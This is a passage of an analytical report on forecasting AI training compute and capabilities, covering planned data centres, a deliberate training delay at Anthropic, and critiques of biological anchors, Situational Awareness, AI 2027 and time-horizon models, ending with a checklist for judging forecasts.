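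Delays look like a bigger threat to Hyperion than the price of power. WWNO's *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (2026) found that one of the three plants would cost $1.76 billion, 63% more than the first estimate. Two other plants had become cheaper, so the whole package cost only 10% more than planned, and Meta told Entergy to go ahead. But the contractor for the $1.76 billion plant was still preparing the site in November, and Entergy had acquired only 41 of the 320 pieces of land it needed for one new power line.

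A decision on the seven extra plants was due in December. Opponents were in court trying to make Meta disclose evidence of how much electricity the site will use. A forecast for 2030 should therefore include a case in which Hyperion stops at its first phase.

### Colossus 3 and the meaning of $50 billion

SpaceX's Colossus 3 is much less certain. On 27 November 2026, Elon Musk announced the name for a proposed campus in Cochise County, Arizona, that could draw up to 6 GW. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the county's planning commission was due to vote on 9 December, although the state's attorney general had asked for a delay. State regulators must also approve the electricity agreements. SpaceX has promised $3.6 billion for grid upgrades, and a local radio station reported that gas turbines would supply power until the utility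 could.

Even if Colossus 3 is approved quickly and construction takes the usual two years, its first gigawatt would come online around the end of 2028. It therefore belongs in a high-end scenario for 2029 or 2030 and adds nothing to a forecast for 2027.

Press reports put the cost of this project at $50 billion. Meta has announced the same budget for Hyperion, up from $10 billion, as the plan grew to 5 GW (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). Both budgets probably leave out most of the chips. If the 6 GW includes cooling, about 4.3 GW is left for computing equipment. At the construction costs used earlier, land, buildings and electrical works for 4.3 GW would cost $51 billion, and servers would bring the total to $163 billion. The corresponding figures for Hyperion are $43 billion and $136 billion. Dividing $50 billion by the full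 cost per gigawatt would therefore underestimate the IT power of either site, at 1.3 GW.

### Deliberate delays

A company may also delay training even when it has the chips. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. WPXI reports that Amodei said the delay was meant to meet a higher standard of safety, not to respond to a particular incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

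A single six-week delay hardly affects a projection to 2030. At 5× a year, compute grows 1.2× in six weeks, so shifting the whole trend six weeks later lowers every later value by 17%. Repeated delays would add up. If each year's largest run started another six weeks late, a fivefold increase would take 58 weeks instead of 52. Growth would fall to 4.2× a year, and the projection from Grok 4 to mid-2030 would be lower by a factor of more than two.

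Amodei also wants governments to block the training of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule could delay the largest runs for much longer than six weeks, while the chips were used for other work. The number of chips sold would then be a poor basis for estimating the size of the largest run.

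## Forecasting AI capabilities from compute

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP may be possible by 2030, but that figure alone isn't enough to predict what the resulting model could do. Forecasters have used compute to predict capabilities in three ways. Some estimate how much compute human-level AI would need, then work out when a developer could afford it. Others take an earlier jump in compute that made models visibly better and estimate when the next jump of that size will come. A third group measures how fast a capability has improved as its inputs grew, and adjusts the trend if growth in those inputs speeds up or slows down.

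### Biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she used it to guess how much compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020. The table gives her guesses, which she called anchors, as summarised in Epoch AI's guide to the report.

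| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
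| Long horizon | A brain-like network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all the anchors were much too low. "Horizon" here means how long a model has to work before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. It is a property of the training task, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures what a finished model can do.

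The other half of the report covers what developers could afford. Cotra assumed that methods would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half. From 2025, spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Together, these give growth in effective compute of

1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5 times a year after 2025

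Combining this with the anchors gave a median date of 2052, with about an 8% chance before 2030 and 78% before 2100.

Six years later, most forecasters think that date is too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's figure for the following years was 200%. Over six years, the first rate compounds to about 5× and the second to about 730×. She had relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognisers, but assumed slower progress than it found because researchers had optimised directly for that narrow test. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

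In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which also allows for AI speeding up research. Effective compute in the model then grew 10.7× a year instead of 3.6×, and the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

A simpler calculation shows why the growth rate matters so much. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. If methods had become 3× as efficient every year since 2020, matching it with 2020 methods would have taken 3⁵ = 243 times as much compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is 5.4 orders of magnitude higher. At a growth rate of 10.7× a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, developers would reach it in 5.2 years.

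| Anchor | Date at 10.7× a year | Date at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10³² | Spring 2028 | Early 2033 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ | Autumn 2030 | Spring 2039 |
| Long horizon, 10³⁷ | Early 2033 | Autumn 2045 |

The three anchors span five orders of magnitude, but at the faster rate of 10.7× a year, their dates span only five years. That rate includes 3.6× annual growth in physical compute, which developers would struggle to sustain into the 2030s.

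In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, because it could then help to build everything else. That made the short-horizon anchor more plausible, since a model learning to code gets feedback quickly. She also found that her 2020 figure for compute per dollar had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. Her new probabilities were 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, so the yearly chance fell from almost four percentage points in the late 2030s to one in the 2040s. When readers questioned the sudden drop, Cotra replied that spending was rising quickly from a low base and could not do so for long, so progress would slow if the boom didn't produce transformative AI.

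Two early criticisms hold up fairly well. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody could know the required compute, and that some new approach would make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has replaced deep learning, though he was right that 2050 was too late. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that an elaborate model depended on one or two rough inputs. He was mainly referring to Moore's law, but he also pointed out that little evidence supported the figure for algorithms.

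Astral Codex Ten treats the corrected date of 2030 as a success for the method. Matching what many forecasters now expect is a weak test, because the predicted event hasn't happened yet. A forecaster who doubted the growth rates in 2020 could have found the problem by rerunning the model with algorithms improving 3× a year. Cotra published tools to do this, but her main result gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

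### Counting orders of magnitude

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AI capabilities without estimating how much compute would match a brain. He started from the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, during which he judged that models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He estimated that effective compute had risen by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude over those years, and asked when it would rise by that much again.

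Aschenbrenner expected half an order a year from more compute and another half from better algorithms. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027:

4.8 years × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4.8 orders of magnitude

He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and work on a project for weeks. A second jump as large as the first would take models from the level of a high-school student to something like an expert colleague. He therefore called it strikingly plausible that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher.

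His forecast for the largest training clusters is easier to score.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's cluster | What exists or is planned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100e, 100 MW | Colossus: 100,000 H100s, about 150 MW | Right |
| 2026 | 1 million H100e, 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.5 million H100e, 1.2 GW | Right |
| 2028 | 10 million H100e, 10 GW | Hyperion: 3.7 million H100e by January 2028 | Probably too high |
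| 2030 | 100 million H100e, 100 GW | Nothing near this size | Too early to score |

The 2026 forecast is impressive given that the largest clusters were about a tenth of the predicted size when it was made. But Aschenbrenner was describing training clusters, and the largest disclosed training run, GPT-6 Astra's, used about 253,000 H100e, so by that measure his figure was four times too high.

No known single site is due to have 10 GW by the end of 2028, so Stock Alarm (2026), a site for investors, was too generous in writing that the 10 GW cluster of 2028 was visibly under construction. The computing target of ten million H100e is nearer, since that much computing power from Nvidia's Rubin chips would need only about 5 GW. If the largest site grows from Colossus 2's present size to 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, and then continues at the same rate, it will reach about 7.6 million at the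 end of that year. A company could reach 10 GW across several sites, but then the forecast would be about a company's total rather than a single cluster.

Aschenbrenner expected a trillion-dollar cluster and $8 trillion a year of AI investment in 2030. Spending would reach about $8 trillion that year if it grew 1.7× a year from $1 trillion in 2026. It would need to grow that fast for chip sales to keep rising 2.5× a year.

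The forecast growth rates have also been fairly accurate. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, training compute rose 37 to 84 times in three and a half years, or 0.45 to 0.55 orders of magnitude a year. Efficiency gains of 3× to 10× a year add another 0.48 to 1.0, which would put Astra 3.2 to 5.4 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 in effective compute. Aschenbrenner's second jump is already complete at the high end of that range and would be complete around the middle of 2028 at the low end.

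A forecaster can get compute right and capabilities wrong, so capability forecasts should be scored separately. The main one is unresolved, with a year left. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes an internal Anthropic survey of 18 researchers about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the software around it. The survey was small and its respondents use the model heavily, but none of them had thought Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, could do so.

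Time horizons also suggest a very large improvement since GPT-4, from 4 minutes to as much as 27 hours, though the two figures were measured on different sets of tasks. Aschenbrenner's predictions of an intelligence explosion and superintelligence from 2028 can't be scored yet. His clearest miss was expecting freely downloadable models to fall behind the leading ones. In mid-2026 the best were only three to six months behind.

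The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's essay is its comparison of AI models with schoolchildren. There is no scale on which the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student equals the gap between a high-school student and an AI researcher. Current models can prove theorems that experts failed to prove, yet they still make mistakes on ordinary work that a careful teenager would avoid. Aschenbrenner could count the orders of magnitude of effective compute correctly and still not know what capabilities the next five would produce.

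### AI 2027's compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research in 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the scenario's hardware figures. It estimated how many chips the world would make, then how companies would divide them, and then how each company would split its share between training and other uses.

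Dean forecasts that the world will have about 80 million H100e in 2027 and that OpenBrain will use 18% of them, or 14 million. The world total is on track, since Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Reaching 80 million two years later would take growth of 2.2× a year, and the stock of chips sold tripled in 2025. OpenBrain's share is also plausible. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and would need to grow 2.9× a year to reach 14 million, which is slower than its recent growth of 4× a year.

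Training runs are behind the forecasts. Dean forecast that OpenBrain would be working on a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, at 16-bit precision, by late 2026. Astra's 0.8 to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP is 6 to 12 times smaller. Even the completed Abilene site would need more than nine months to do 10²⁸ FLOP at 40% utilisation. A larger secret run is possible, but Dean and Aschenbrenner both seem to have forecast the supply of chips well and overestimated how much of it a company would put into one model.

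If the 2027 date in the AI 2027 scenario proves too early, that alone would not refute its writers' forecasts. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of them, described it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, already had a median forecast of 2028, and other writers had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The group has since compared events with the scenario several times. In April 2026 it judged that reality was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and in August 70% to 90% as fast. These averages combine measures that differed widely. Data centres and revenue were near the predicted path, but the group's own early estimate was that AI was adding only 17% of the predicted boost to research, the most important measure for a forecast about AI doing research. By November, the group put AI's contribution to research five months ahead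 of the scenario.

### The AI Futures model

In December 2025 the group published a mathematical model to replace the story's dates. In the model, more chips and better methods raise effective compute, which makes AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better methods. The main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. At first the researchers used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute the Automated Coder would require.

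Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, show how much depends on judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder needed a horizon of three years of human work at an 80% success rate. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he cut this to one year. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% was about an hour, and a working year has about 2,000 hours, so with steady doublings:

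log₂ 6,000 × 5.5 months = 69 months

log₂ 2,000 × 4 months = 44 months

The two changes bring the date forward by 25 months, 6 from the lower requirement and 19 from the faster doubling. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half. The median date was earlier than this calculation suggests because later doublings can come faster in the model.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2× in August 2026, that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20×, and that the part above 1 was doubling every five months:

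log₂ (19 ÷ 1) × 5 months = 21 months, or May 2028

This short version leaves out compute. The full model converts uplift into effective compute, so a chip shortage can slow progress. The starting value is also uncertain. METR's experiments found an uplift of only 1.04× to 1.2×, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2× moves the date to May 2029.

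| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | – | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The ranges around the medians are wide. In August, Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The milestone in the last row, Superhuman AI Researcher, is harder to reach than the others. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

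In November, METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, largely because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%.

The researchers then discarded the simulated futures that did not match the new figure. In the remaining ones, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, or later when they also required AI's effect to have been only 1.2× in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the researchers concluded that 2027 was likely if nobody deliberately slows development.

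There are good reasons to treat that conclusion as tentative. The model gave only a 4% chance to what then happened, so the model itself may be wrong, and the simulations that match the outcome come from the part of it that its authors trusted least. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not settle on one. They wrote quickly and warned that their work might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. Their most important evidence was METR's report on a single company, which had removed most of the supporting data.

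### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

The AI Futures researchers let AI speed up research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made the opposite assumption, that experiments need chips and extra researchers, human or artificial, can't get around a shortage of them. They built the forecast from two relationships:

- A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute.
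- Once growth has settled down, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of the compute that researchers use for experiments.

If training and experiments each get a steady share of a company's research compute, both parts of effective compute grow in proportion to the total. The formula is then

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

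with growth measured in orders of magnitude or doublings a year. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 3 hours in August 2025. Suppose horizons keep doubling every 7 months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, while compute grows 4× a year. Suppose also that budgets stop growing in January 2028, and compute then grows only 1.4× a year, through better chips. The target is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours.

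1. The target is log₂ (167 ÷ 3) = 5.8 doublings away. Without a slowdown, these take 41 months, so a model reaches it at the end of 2028.
2. By January 2028, 29 months have passed. That is enough for 4.1 doublings, which leaves 1.7.
3. After the slowdown, each doubling takes 7 × (log 4 ÷ log 1.4) = 29 months.
4. The remaining doublings take 48 months, so a model reaches the target at the end of 2031, three years late.

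The same method gives very different delays for other targets and trends. The lower half of the table starts from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Trend | Target | No slowdown | Slowdown in 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | One month of work | End of 2028 | End of 2031 | 3 years |
| 7 months | One year of work | Early 2031 | Summer 2040 | 9.5 years |
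| 3.6 months | One month of work | September 2027 | September 2027 | None |
| 3.6 months | One year of work | Autumn 2028 | Early 2031 | 2.3 years |

A slowdown in compute growth doesn't affect targets that models reach before it starts, and it delays distant targets most. Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern when they used OpenAI's spending forecast. In their projection, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years, because models reach any given horizon later at 80% than at 50%.

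The paper also checks two of its assumptions. Including human researchers as an input made little difference, since halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns mattered much more. If each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

So far, horizons have grown faster than the trend in the paper. Doubling every 7 months from GPT-5's 3 hours would have given about 14 hours by November 2026. METR reported twice that, though it had added new tasks. The paper predicts a slowdown only from about 2028, so these results don't test that prediction.

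### Is compute really the cause?

Any two quantities that grow exponentially form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic scales. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6× a year, so a chart of time horizons against headcount would look much like one against compute, but it wouldn't show that a hiring freeze would stop progress.

The best way to isolate the effect of compute is to vary it while holding methods fixed. Whitfill and colleagues did this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share most of their training methods. Ten times the training compute was associated with a horizon about 2.8 times as long. After an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute, a single slope for both families explained about 95% of the variation within them. This is evidence that compute matters, but two families are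 a small sample, the gains showed signs of levelling off in the largest models, and the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

The acceleration since 2024 is harder to explain. The doubling time of horizons has fallen from 7 months to 3.6, so their growth rate has nearly doubled, while the compute of the largest known runs has grown no faster than before. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, it would not have accelerated.

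The link between compute and capabilities could still hold, because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) tenfold every few months from a very small base. On this view, the relevant compute did accelerate, and the effect should fade once RL takes up a large share of training. Some forecasters expected the 7-month pace to return by the end of 2026, but METR's November measurement does not show this yet.

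### What if nobody knows the required level?

Cotra's biological anchors put the compute needed to train transformative AI anywhere from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the necessary time horizon by a factor of three after seeing one new model. Critics conclude that any date calculated from such thresholds is a guess.

When compute grows quickly, even a large error in the estimated compute requirement moves the forecast date fairly little. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by about three years when effective compute grows 10.7× a year. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's result hardly changes when every anchor is removed except the human brain with a horizon of hours to days. If growth slows to 2.5× a year, the same 1,000-fold error moves the date by about 7.5 years, so a forecast that extends past a compute slowdown needs a much more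 accurate estimate of the requirement than one that ends before it.

Using several methods helps only if they can give different results. In August the AI Futures researchers set the requirement in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and were surprised that all three gave similar dates. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs. But the same few people made all the guesses, with the same general expectations about when AI would automate coding, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if groups working separately had reached it.

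### When AI does the research

If AI takes over research, progress may no longer follow compute as it did before. The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes human researchers gives a rough idea of how far progress could diverge from compute. It gives labour a weight of 0.67 in research and experimental compute a weight of 0.33. The table extends the model by treating AI researchers as additional labour.

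| Compute growth per year | Research labour growth per year | Horizon growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.4× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| 4× | 10× | 4.5× |
| 1.4× | 10× | 2.4× |

If human labour grows 1.6× a year, a compute slowdown cuts horizon growth from 2.6× to 1.4×. If AI makes research labour grow tenfold a year, horizons grow almost as fast during the slowdown as they did before it. The tenfold figure is only illustrative, and labour substitutes for chips more easily in the equation than many researchers think possible. If experiments can't run without more chips, horizon growth in each of the two lower rows should be much closer to that in the upper row with the same compute growth.

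In spring 2026, Todd cited an estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, well below the 4× they reported themselves. Because research also needs compute, he thought this would speed up progress by only about 1.2×. He thought Mythos Preview's strong results were more likely a fluke or the product of one unusually large training run. METR's report half a year later makes his scepticism harder to defend, though its margin of error is wide.

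Capabilities could also lag behind as compute rises. Companies might use most new chips to serve customers, as they seem to have done recently, or run short of good training data. They might also hold models back. Since August 2026 the AI Futures researchers have said explicitly that their dates apply only if development goes as fast as technically feasible. A reader who expects laws or agreements to slow development would need to add that delay separately.

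### A checklist for judging a forecast

- Look for the exact event. "Human-level AI by 2030" can mean a model that codes without supervision or one that can do every office job, and the AI Futures researchers expect these at different times.
- Check which compute the forecaster is projecting. The largest training run has been harder to predict than the world's stock of chips or the largest site.
- Find the input with the least evidence behind it and rerun the sum with a value at each end of its plausible range. If the date moves by more than the stated margin of error, the margin is too narrow.
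- Ask what links compute to the capability. Experiments that change compute and hold methods fixed are worth more than two lines rising together.
- Check whether efficiency gains appear twice. A trend in time horizons or benchmark scores already includes better algorithms, so multiplying it by a separate efficiency rate counts them again.
- Repeat the calculation with compute growth falling to 1.4× a year from 2028. If the forecast date is later than that, the result should change a great deal.
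- See how the forecaster treats AI's contribution to research. Leaving it out and letting it grow without limit are both strong assumptions, and the forecast should give a date for each.
- Look up earlier versions. A median that has moved by two years in eight months will probably move again, and the reasons for past changes show which evidence the forecaster finds persuasive.
- Write down now what would count against the forecast within a year, such as a time horizon, a disclosed training total or a site that should be running. Without such a test, the forecaster can explain away almost any outcome.
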